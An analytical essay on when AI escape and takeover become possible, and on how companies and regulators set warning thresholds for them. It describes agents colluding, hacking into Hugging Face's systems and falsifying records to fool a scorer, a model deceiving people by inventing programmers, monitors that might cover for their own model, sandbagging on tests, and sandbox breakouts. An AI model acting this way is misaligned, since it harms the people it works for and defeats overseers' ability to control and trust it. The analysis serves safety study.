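An AI could avoid the rent by running on hacked machines, but it would have to replace them as their owners found out. If it had a thousand copies and each machine lasted ten days on average, it would need to take over 100 suitable machines a day to stay the same size. If only 19% of its attempts worked, as in Qwen3.5-122B's easy tests, it would need about 530 attempts a day. The population shrinks if each copy sets up fewer than one successor, on average, before someone removes it.

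Making many copies of itself would make an AI harder to remove completely but easier to notice. If owners discover 10% of hacked machines each month, a single copy has about a 28% chance of lasting a year. If the discoveries were independent, a few hundred copies out of a thousand would survive that long. But they probably wouldn't be independent, because defenders who find one copy can learn what its network traffic looks like and search for the others.

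By this arithmetic, an escaped AI would do better to hide inside an AI company. The company pays for the chips and electricity, and a few extra agents are hard to pick out among thousands of legitimate ones. METR's study concentrated on this case, which is also the focus of the most worrying interpretation of the July attack.

### Dependence on people, and on other AIs

An AI without a body still depends on people to generate its electricity, make its chips and replace them when they fail. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra describes a "self-sufficient" AI as one with the mines, factories, power plants and robots to keep growing without human labour. It could maintain and repair itself even if a plague killed everyone. An AI that killed everyone before reaching that point would soon lose its power supply.

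This is a strong argument against an AI deliberately planning early human extinction. It is weaker against other catastrophes, because an AI might not care about surviving, or might kill millions of people while leaving enough alive to run the power stations.

An escaped AI's dependence on people gives them leverage only if they know what to switch off. Power station staff supply electricity to thousands of businesses without knowing what those businesses do, and would supply a hidden AI in the same way. Even if they knew about it, they might have to cut power to a whole datacentre to be sure of stopping it.

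The usual reply to the objection is that an AI could pay or deceive people to do its physical work. Claude Mythos 5 attempted this kind of deception at AISI by inventing programmers, but it failed. Managing people and premises is a different skill. 80,000 Hours describes an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which an AI ran a shop in San Francisco. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and listed them as merchandise, and its mistakes with the staff rota closed the shop for three days. An AI with that level of skill would struggle to run a secret laboratory.

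Another reply is that an AI does not need its own industry to cause mass harm, because weapons already exist. Using them would take less physical work, but the AI would have to deceive or coerce people whose job is to guard them, who are harder targets than shop staff.

An AI could also wait until robots and automated factories had made people less necessary. Running a hidden copy of a small model would cost only about $53,000 a year. But the longer it waited, the greater the chance that somebody would find it, and the further its abilities would fall behind those of newer models. It would do better inside an AI company, where it might be able to bring the newer models over to its side.

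Authorised AIs are another obstacle. A thousand rogue copies of the smaller model would occupy 2,000 chips, a small fraction of what a leading AI company has. The company could use far more copies of a better model to read network records, hunt for intruders and find security flaws before the rogue AI did. If most AIs remain under human control, an escaped one would face opponents that are as fast as it is and much more numerous.

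But the July attack suggests they might not all be opponents. Hundreds of the agents that OpenAI had started for authorised tests joined in.

Companies also mostly monitor their models with other copies of their own models. 80,000 Hours describes testing such a monitor by showing it invented examples of its own misconduct and seeing whether it reports them. The companies were not yet doing this at scale in May, because most did not think AIs would cover for one another. Monitors from a rival company would be less likely to collude, but a company may need the rival's permission to use them this way.

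### How far did the July attack go towards takeover?

Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, wrote in her own newsletter in late August that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the passage at length.

Cotra was comparing the attack with earlier cheating, not giving a 50% probability of a takeover. Six months before, the cheating researchers knew about was on the scale of a single agent editing a test so that it would pass. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days on plans that outlasted any one of them, and tried to falsify the records of what they had done. She thought another increase of this size in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could motivate agents to try very hard to keep a secret deployment going inside their developer. She also thought frontier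 agents would probably be able to do this within six months.

In her scenario, the hidden agents weaken the company's security and monitoring, and recruit more capable models as the company develops them. The company hands over more of its work to AI, until the agents effectively control both the company and the development of future models. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on those models, which would let the agents seize what she calls hard power. The agents don't need robots or weapons at the start, because people keep supplying the computers and later connect the AI to everything else.

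Each step is plausible, but the July attack is evidence mainly for the first. The agents found flaws, cooperated and got into a company's internal systems, but they did not show that they could hide from people looking for them, make money or pursue an aim for months. Most of them were trying to influence an automated scorer. Cotra replies that they could easily have been more secretive if they had been trying to fool human investigators. That is possible, but METR found in the spring that agents were poor at this, and nobody has shown how much they had improved by July.

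Dwarkesh Patel wrote that the public evidence was consistent with agents having set up a persistent rogue deployment inside OpenAI after 12 July, or even having copied out their own weights. He doubted that they had, "because we'd see the fires from space by now". This is a weak reason, since an AI trying to survive would avoid causing visible damage. A better reason is that OpenAI had shut down nearly every workload running the experimental model's family by 23 July, though this relies on OpenAI's own account.

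Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. The word does suggest rebellion, whereas most of the agents in these incidents were trying to get a good score. But METR's definition of a rogue deployment requires only that agents run without human knowledge or permission. Agents that set one up to pass a test would be just as hard to remove as agents that rebelled.

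In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, placed three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 on its loss-of-control scale. It left open whether the leading companies had crossed a shared capability threshold. The assessment dates from 6 August, almost three weeks before the detailed reports revealed how many agents had taken part.

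Cotra expects agents to be capable of a hidden deployment by the end of her six-month forecast period, in late February 2027. No agent would need to keep running until then. The deployment could begin with a stolen key that nobody has cancelled, like those the July attackers left in OpenAI's package mirror.

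## Can an AI cause a catastrophe without escaping?

Cotra's scenario depends on agents that hide from their developer. But a model that hides nothing could also contribute to a catastrophe, if a customer asked it for help with a weapon or its owners gave it more authority than they could take back. If such catastrophes can happen sooner than an escape, a developer who watches only for signs of escape would miss the earlier threshold.

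### Misuse of an obedient model

Suppose someone asks a model for help with a biological weapon and the model provides it. A perfect sandbox wouldn't prevent the harm, because the help is in the model's answers, which the operators intend users to receive. This can happen even if the model has no goals of its own and deceives no one.

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues from cases like this that the first AI risks to whole societies will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre everywhere else. An expert who wanted to create a new pathogen would need only a model that was strong in biology. However, the article says that loss of control does depend on general intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with Transformer's description of the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control.

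Most people who might misuse a model aren't virologists, so the risk depends a lot on how much it can help a beginner. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best AI models of summer 2025, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. For eight weeks, both groups worked without guidance in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked on causes no known disease.

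The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, so the trial found no sign that AI helped beginners to finish them.

The AI did seem to help participants make progress. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached that step. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

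This is weak evidence that the models were safe. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few participants finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They warn against using the result as a worst case, since the participants had little training in using AI and later models make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences. On the other hand, the trial gave participants a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading.

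How much help each person gets may matter less than how many people try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year attempt to build such a weapon and each has a one in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. An AI that makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to work raises that chance to about 1.4%. If the AI also leads ten times as many people to try, the chance rises to about 13%. The trial can't show whether AI would lead more people to try, because Hong and colleagues paid everyone to attend. People in the AI group did, however, start more of the tasks.

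### What developers now say about biology

The models in the trial were more than a year old when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 appeared in September. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In November, it reached the same conclusion about new weapons for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden leap in capability.

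Anthropic protects against misuse mainly by restricting customers' access rather than the underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial research in those fields can apply for Mythos.

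This kind of protection can fail without an attacker defeating it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters were off for 11 months. Anthropic pays its contractors and can presumably identify them, so each of these chats probably carried less risk than one with an anonymous customer.

Even when the filters work, the company may not know what it has stopped. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made chikungunya, a painful mosquito-borne disease, spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's systems blocked the request, but the company could not determine whether research of this kind served a legitimate purpose, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked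 Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026).

### Which threshold came first?

Going by events, AI escape came before any AI-assisted biological weapon. OpenAI's agents were getting online without permission by May 2026, while Anthropic's reports on biology describe requests it blocked, not weapons anybody built.

Judging by precautions, the biological danger came before the danger of escape. An 11-month gap in the filters, which came to light in August 2026, must have begun by September 2025, so Anthropic already thought the filters necessary months before the escapes of 2026. The comparison is also uneven, because a laboratory can test an agent by letting it try to break out of a sandbox, but it can't test a beginner by letting them try to build a real weapon.

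Either way, AIs crossed the two thresholds within about a year of each other. That is evidence against the claim that an AI can escape its operators' control well before it can help cause mass physical harm, at least in biology. But both thresholds were fairly low. The agents that escaped soon lost their access, and Anthropic's judgement covers help with known weapons, some of which could not kill on a large scale.

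Defenders of the escape threshold can reply that when a person misuses an AI, others can still stop that person. The person has to buy materials, find somewhere to work and keep quiet for months, and a supplier, a colleague or the police may notice. The chikungunya proposal was a request for scientific funding, so other people would have read the plan. The developer can also close the customer's account and retrain the model, which doesn't resist. An escaped AI might resist correction, and it could hire or deceive a beginner and guide them through the laboratory work, so progress in biology makes a later escape more dangerous.

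Stopping the person misusing an AI helps only if it happens in time. An infectious disease keeps spreading after police arrest the person who released it. It therefore seems that misuse could cause mass deaths sooner than escape could, but that escape is more likely to leave people unable to respond at all.

### Freeing an AI on purpose

An AI doesn't need to break out if its owners open the door. Sotala gives five reasons why they might:

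- They expect to make money, or fear that they will lose to competitors who have given their own AIs more freedom.
- They are criminals or terrorists and want the damage.
- They think it is wrong to keep the AI confined, perhaps because they believe it has moral rights.
- They are confident that it is safe, either because it seems too weak to do harm or because it seems to have good values.
- They are desperate. Someone close to death might free an AI in the hope that it will find a cure.

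Programmers already act on a small-scale version of the commercial reason when they turn off Claude Code's permission checks for convenience. Sotala imagines owners going much further and putting an AI in charge of a major corporation, with free use of the corporation's resources. That AI would start with money, staff and a legal identity, the things an escaped AI would find hardest to get.

Of the five reasons, confidence in the AI's safety is the least independent. If an AI deliberately did badly on tests of its abilities, or pretended to have good values, and its owners then freed it, it would have manipulated them into doing so. That would be an escape through the gatekeeper, even if the gatekeeper thought of it as an ordinary product launch.

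The other four reasons don't require any manipulation. A defender of the escape threshold can still reply that owners can withdraw the power they grant. A company that regrets giving an AI control of its purchasing can take the job back, unless the AI can trick the staff or has taken over the computers they would use to remove it. On this view, owners may give an AI power voluntarily, but it can keep that power against their wishes only if it is good enough at manipulation or hacking. This is largely right for a single company that changes its mind early, but it doesn't cover criminals who never change their minds or owners who have come to depend on the AI.

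### The adviser nobody overrules

Sotala also describes an AI that stays confined but is in control anyway. Officially it only advises a corporation, but its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it.

Deferring to such an adviser can be rational. Suppose a manager gets 80% of yes-or-no decisions right, an AI gets 99% right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 21% of decisions, and the AI will be right in about 96% of those cases. If the AI were also right only 80% of the time, each would be right in half of their disagreements.

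So an AI can gain this sort of authority without any skill at deception, as soon as its judgement is better than that of the person who could overrule it. But the 99% comes from past decisions and is a poor guide to decisions where the AI's goals differ from the company's. An AI could give excellent advice about product launches for years and still give bad advice about whether to install a stronger monitor.

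In Sotala's example, Google follows a strategy AI's advice and becomes steadily more powerful. The AI nudges the company into increasingly questionable actions. It also writes code that is too hard for people to understand and that quietly sabotages other people's AI projects. The AI therefore uses both manipulation and hacking, but it does so late in the story and needs less skill than it would to escape, because the people involved already trust it and run its code.

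### Does gradual delegation have a threshold?

In Sotala's "gradual takeover", companies, governments and individuals hand over one job after another to various narrow AI systems, rather than ceding control to a single adviser. Later upgrades make some of those systems generally intelligent. People know this is risky but carry on because the AIs are very good at their work and so much now depends on them.

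*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that this is no longer only a forecast. It describes certain advanced AI systems as "de facto centers of power" that shape information and coordinate people's behaviour, rather than just tools of existing institutions. That may be a fair description of their influence, but a system that affects what millions of people read is still far from one that people couldn't switch off.

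Each job in this process has its own small threshold, the point at which the AI does it better or more cheaply than a person, so no single level of AI ability marks the start. Crossing each threshold looks like good news. The nearest thing to a decisive threshold is the point at which an institution could no longer take a job back in time. Suppose a company uses an AI to balance supply and demand on an electricity grid. If the grid would fail within minutes without the AI, and training human operators would take 18 months, the company has passed that point. It might have done so when its last experienced operator retired, without any change in the AI.

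This dependence is easy to test, unlike skill at deception, because the company can switch the AI off for an afternoon and see whether its staff can cope.

Someone who thinks escape is decisive could rightly object that depending on an AI doesn't make it hostile, just as a hospital's dependence on electricity doesn't make the power supply hostile. A catastrophe would still require the AI to act against people or to fail everywhere at once. But an AI that people can't do without needs very little cunning to act against them, because they may decide that removing it would be worse than leaving it in place.

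### Is power given or taken?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI is a tool, comparable to electricity or the internet, that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, holds that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a bank that requires two human signatures on a large transfer will still require them when its software becomes more capable.

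*Existential and/or Normal Technology* traces the central disagreement to the relationship between capability and power. People who fear superintelligence assume that a more capable AI will, more or less inevitably, be more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and rules decide how much power a capable AI gets. If they are right, evaluators should measure what people have let AI do, and tests of its hacking skill are only indirectly useful.

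In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore don't want society to rely on aligning models or on keeping them out of the wrong hands. They call resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence.

The blog Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* also favours resilience, though its starting point is more pessimistic. It assumes an AI with no miraculous technology that manipulates people no better than the best human con artist. It argues that the AI's speed, memory and planning could still make it dangerous if somebody gave it a destructive goal. Yet the same AI could do nothing of interest in a datacentre in the middle of the Amazon jungle. The danger comes partly from strangers being able to rent computers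 anonymously and knowing one another mainly through screens, and people can change some of these conditions.

The July attack is the best evidence against the idea that risk begins only at deployment. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the agents, and the agents took authority over Hugging Face's servers that nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that institutions failed when OpenAI's staff dismissed the warnings, and succeeded when Hugging Face shut the agents out. The attack therefore supports their view of remedies, but it is evidence against their view of where the danger begins.

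They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The quiz experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is some evidence against this, but it compared Claude with paid participants rather than teams of trained persuaders, so the question is still open.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical response, argues that technical progress on alignment is urgent. The AI 2027 team, which expects superintelligence fairly soon, holds a similar view. But in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the team and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned and should not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They would not let current AIs run datacentres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions by themselves. They disagree about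 what happens later, because the AI 2027 team expects every control other than alignment to fail as AIs become increasingly superhuman.

The shared rule works for power that people can choose to withhold. It would prevent most disasters that begin with voluntary release or careless delegation, but it would not stop an AI that can break into systems it was never given access to. The rule stops being enough at roughly the escape threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and think this is more likely if AI comes to automate AI research.

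The routes call for different defences, and a sandbox is the main one only for escape:

| Route | Ability the AI needs | Who must err | Does a sandbox help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Skill in one dangerous field, such as biology | The developer, if its filters fail, and then everyone who might have noticed the person | No, because the harm leaves in permitted answers |
| Voluntary release | Enough to seem useful, safe or deserving of freedom | The owner, unless the owner wants the damage | No, because the owner opens it |
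| The adviser nobody overrules | Better judgement than the people it advises | Managers who stop checking | Very little, because people act on the advice |
| Gradual delegation | Reliable work in one job after another | Many institutions that lose the ability to do without it | No, because the jobs require access |
| Escape | Enough skill at manipulation or hacking to defeat its own keepers | Staff who fall for a trick or leave a flaw, and then miss the alarm | Yes, by raising the ability needed and perhaps giving a warning |

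## How do companies and governments decide that the threshold is near?

A sandbox prevents escape only while the model inside lacks the ability to break out, so a developer needs warning before a model gains that ability. Since 2023, leading AI companies have tried to decide in advance which abilities would worry them, how to test for each one, and what to do if a model has it.

### If-then commitments

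Under each of these promises, if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls such an ability a tripwire and tries to work out how to choose one. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published detailed commitments, but had explained little about how they arrived at them. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, so he is not a neutral observer.

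A commitment of this kind needs a named ability, a test for it, a margin of safety and a required response. For escape, a company might name the ability to break out of an up-to-date virtual machine. It could give the model 50 attempts on a machine like the company's own, and promise to move the model to computers with no outside connection once the model succeeds too often.

The margin determines what success rate counts as "too often". Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it succeeds in 50% of attempts, and success rates have been rising by three percentage points a month. The company tests every four months, and new safeguards take three months to build. A model that narrowly passes one test could therefore improve for seven months, or 21 points, before the safeguards are ready, so the alarm has to go off at 29%. If the test also understates the model's ability by ten points, the alarm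 has to go off at 19%. Even that margin is too small if the ability arrives in a jump, which may happen with the ability to chain several flaws together.

Karnofsky wants tripwires that a model might reach fairly soon, that correspond to a plausible and very damaging threat, and that are specific enough to test. He also limits them to risks that are hard to reduce, since a company can take an easy precaution straight away. This matters for escape because some of OpenAI's mistakes in 2026 were easy to correct. A company can withdraw a shared login without waiting for a threshold, but it needs one for measures that would set its work back by months, such as rebuilding a research cluster or halting a large training run.

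His six candidates are:

- advising a non-expert on making a chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state develop far more damaging weapons of these kinds
- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective
- raising a moderately resourced state's hacking to the level of the top intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable software flaws
- automating AI research

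Karnofsky's list of tripwires does not include escape. The two hacking tripwires cover skills that an escaping AI would use, but he mainly describes the danger as coming from people who use the AI. He would measure persuasion by something like the cost of changing one vote. He hopes this would also give some warning of an AI that could manipulate a company's employees, though winning over voters cheaply is quite different from getting one engineer to break a rule. He mentions planning, coordination and evading oversight only as possible additions.

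Karnofsky also explains why easy tests stop being reassuring once a model passes them. A model that can't answer exam questions about hacking probably can't hack a well-defended company, but passing the exam is only weak evidence that it can. He therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. A model that passes one might still lack the dangerous ability, but no practical test could show that, so the company should act as if the model had it.

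### What the three companies promise

The first three company policies had much in common. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, they set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate, and called for tests to bring out a model's full abilities. The policies have since diverged.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
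| Version compared | 3.4 (July 2026) | 2 (April 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) |
| Hacking | No formal threshold in the 2025 policy; limits on access to Mythos models since April 2026 | High and Critical levels | A critical level, under misuse |
| Manipulation | No threshold in the 2025 policy | Dropped in 2025; back in a separate framework in May 2026 | Added in version 3.0, under misuse |
| Autonomy | Automated AI research, in its risk reports; replication removed from one set of thresholds | AI self-improvement has levels; replication is only a research topic | Automated AI research |
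| Loss of control | Misalignment, in its risk reports | In the separate framework of May 2026 | Exploratory levels, given as illustrations |
| If a model crosses a line | Anthropic sets out the risk and its safeguards in published reports | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | No outside release until the company finds the risk acceptable |

Anthropic's approach has changed the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February, Anthropic announced a new approach meant to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic (2026)). The main parts of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are recommendations for the industry, a roadmap for the company's safety work, and risk reports, some of which outsiders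 review.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it favours honesty about constraints over promises that a company won't keep. That seems right, but a published report can't stop a model unless someone with the power to act reads it.

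OpenAI has kept fixed capability levels in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). An internal safety group advises the company's leadership, which decides whether safeguards are good enough. The framework tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Decoder reports that autonomous replication, sandbagging and bypassing safety mechanisms are in a second group, for which OpenAI was still developing tests.

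*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of this version, points out that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment. This is sensible for a model that might hack its way out, but a model that was poor at hacking and very good at deceiving staff would not trigger them.

The earlier version of OpenAI's framework had a category for persuasion. thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes its Critical level, which required a model to be able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their interests. OpenAI dropped the category because it thought persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, an argument thezvi found entirely unconvincing. The Critical level was much too high to serve as a warning of escape, because an AI may need to persuade only one gatekeeper.

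In May 2026, OpenAI added manipulation back to the risks it tracks, in the *Frontier Governance Framework* it wrote to meet European and Californian rules. The framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as for hacking and weapons.

What a company must do at a threshold can also depend on its competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic's policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Such clauses let a company's response to the same ability vary with what its competitors do, so the least careful company may influence the others.

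Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below the dangerous level to leave a margin of safety. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) explains that if a model stays below its alert threshold, the company assumes that no model developed before the next regular tests will reach the dangerous level. This works only if progress between tests is no faster than the company expects.

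### What the law adds

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign it agree to assess the risk of losing control of a model, along with the risks of hacking, manipulation and mass-casualty weapons. They must define risk tiers and apply a safety margin in case tests understate a model's abilities or someone gets around its safeguards. The code thus requires most parts of an if-then commitment, but the companies still choose where to set the tiers.

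California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must address catastrophic risks, including a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

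However, loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not qualify on that ground. It might qualify on another, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test meant to provoke it. OpenAI's agents tampered with the records of their own actions, but mostly to fool an automated scorer, so whether they meet this definition seems open to argument. A state that relied on these reports alone could learn about an escape only after it had hurt someone.

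### An inability argument, step by step

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company wanted to show that the model could not do severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company.
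2. An AI under similar oversight would therefore need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans.
3. It would also need basic situational awareness, or it could not work out what to sabotage and whom to avoid.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of both abilities.
5. Since severe harm would require both, lacking either one is enough to make the model safe.

Barrett and colleagues, a team of six, spent about four person-months looking for ways in which this argument could fail.

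The reviewers dispute the first step by citing two accidents. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, a change went through a privileged route and the ordinary controls failed to stop it, without anyone having to hide anything. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Google could reply that it was writing about sabotage, not accidents. But if an honest mistake can get past the controls, sabotage that looks like a mistake probably can too.

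The next two steps treat stealth and situational awareness as properties of the model alone. But an agent's instructions, saved notes and tool results may give it much of the information it needs. It can also take a series of actions that each look harmless, without special skill at hiding. Google mainly tested the model, not the complete agent that its employees would use.

Barrett and colleagues judged the tests moderate evidence that Gemini did badly at those particular tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use. Google also had no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging.

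The either-or in the last step makes the argument look stronger than it is. Suppose Google were 90% sure that the model lacked stealth and 90% sure that it lacked situational awareness. If the two judgements were independent, the chance that it had both would be 1%. If the model had deliberately done badly on both tests, both judgements would be wrong, and the chance could be as high as 10%. And if there is a 20% chance that severe harm doesn't require both abilities, testing those abilities further won't reduce that chance. The reviewers suggest, for example, that a model with situational awareness but no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight.

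Even a sound argument would soon be out of date. Google applied it to immediate successors within four months, but developers are always trying to improve planning and awareness of context because these make a model more useful. The reviewers also could not tell what Google meant by "severe harm", or whether "internal deployment" covered only Google DeepMind or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

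They judged the case by the standards of industries such as aviation, and say its gaps reflect the state of the whole field. They also praise Google for setting out its reasoning more explicitly than most companies. It is unclear whether Google ever used the argument to make a decision.

### Skills an escape needs, and skills that only help

Barrett and colleagues also worked out how an AI could do severe harm after an employee's mistake, and which abilities it would need.

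| The employee's mistake | Abilities the AI must have | Abilities that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Giving an agent in a test sandbox a powerful account and open internet access | Hacking; planning over a long task | Situational awareness, stealth, persuasion |
| Approving a coding agent's change to an important system without adequate review | Writing and changing code | Persuasion, situational awareness, stealth |
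| Rushing out a patch from an AI that hunts for security flaws | Hacking; writing and changing code | Persuasion, stealth, situational awareness |

In the first case, an escape, the agent explores what its account can reach, collects credentials and sets up a lasting base outside the company. None of the three cases requires the abilities that Google's safety case tested.

The reviewers drew up these lists through discussion rather than experiments, but they published them in April 2026, and the events of that July fit the lists well. OpenAI's agents were good at hacking and worked for days, but they made little effort to hide from people and decided not to approach anyone. Claude Mythos 5 got far in its attack even though it misunderstood, or seemed to misunderstand, whom it was attacking.

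A threshold based on stealth, situational awareness and persuasion can miss a model that is already able to escape. Google DeepMind's exploratory levels for misalignment have this weakness because they rely on tests of stealth and situational awareness. A company could correctly find that its model lacks both abilities and still need a much better sandbox to contain it.

The tests are useful for a later stage, because an agent that has escaped needs stealth to stay out. METR found in the spring that agents were poor at it. A company might therefore set a first alarm for hacking combined with long-term planning, and a second for stealth. The right order depends on the sandbox, though. An AI with no network connection and no software flaw to exploit may only be able to escape by persuading a person.

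### A scale for incidents

Tests are meant to give warning before anything happens, but the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) published a scale in February 2026 for judging events afterwards. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for approaching threats. Analysts look for seven signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. They then assign a level on the scale.

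| Level | What analysts have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in systems that people really use, or several findings that point to the same sign |
| 3 | Several such incidents, with a consistent pattern across different uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
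| 5 | Controls no longer work, and there is harm on a large scale |

IST placed the summer's incidents at Level 2 because the agents' behaviour had spread from tests to real systems and because all the incidents showed the same sign, unauthorised acquisition of resources. IST also thought that the agents were focused on their tasks rather than pursuing a broader aim.

A higher level would be defensible. The descriptions of Level 4 include three signs in one case, and IST itself found three in the UK AI Security Institute's incident: unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation. They also include measurable harm, which the attack on Hugging Face caused. These incidents reach Level 4 if meeting one description is enough, but fall well short if a case has to meet every description, because they were not widespread. Someone could also argue for Level 3, since agents from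 two companies behaved in similar ways within a few months.

A score on the scale matters less than how people respond to it. The scale doesn't require a specific response at each level, so it can't replace an if-then commitment. Its main use is to make analysts record the same details each time. For example, IST noticed that in every case somebody had switched off some of the safety filters, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was some route to the internet. A company can check for these three conditions before a test without measuring the model.

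Politicians responded to the events rather than to any capability level. A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records.

### Tests that miss, and alarms that come too early

A test can easily understate what a model will do in practice, and a short test can't show what an agent will try after days of work. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. The model could work for a long time, which gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited use.

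A test can also become too easy. OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model develops exploits from known flaws. A perfect score sets only a lower limit on a model's ability and cannot show whether the next model is better. Astra's score might also be too high, because the model could have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a replacement test with 20 flaws that had become public more recently. While taking the new test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

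OpenAI then asked experts to try Astra on a well-defended web browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both, broke out of the browser's sandbox and took full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account. This test is close to what Karnofsky meant by a limit eval, and it was much more conclusive than the benchmark.

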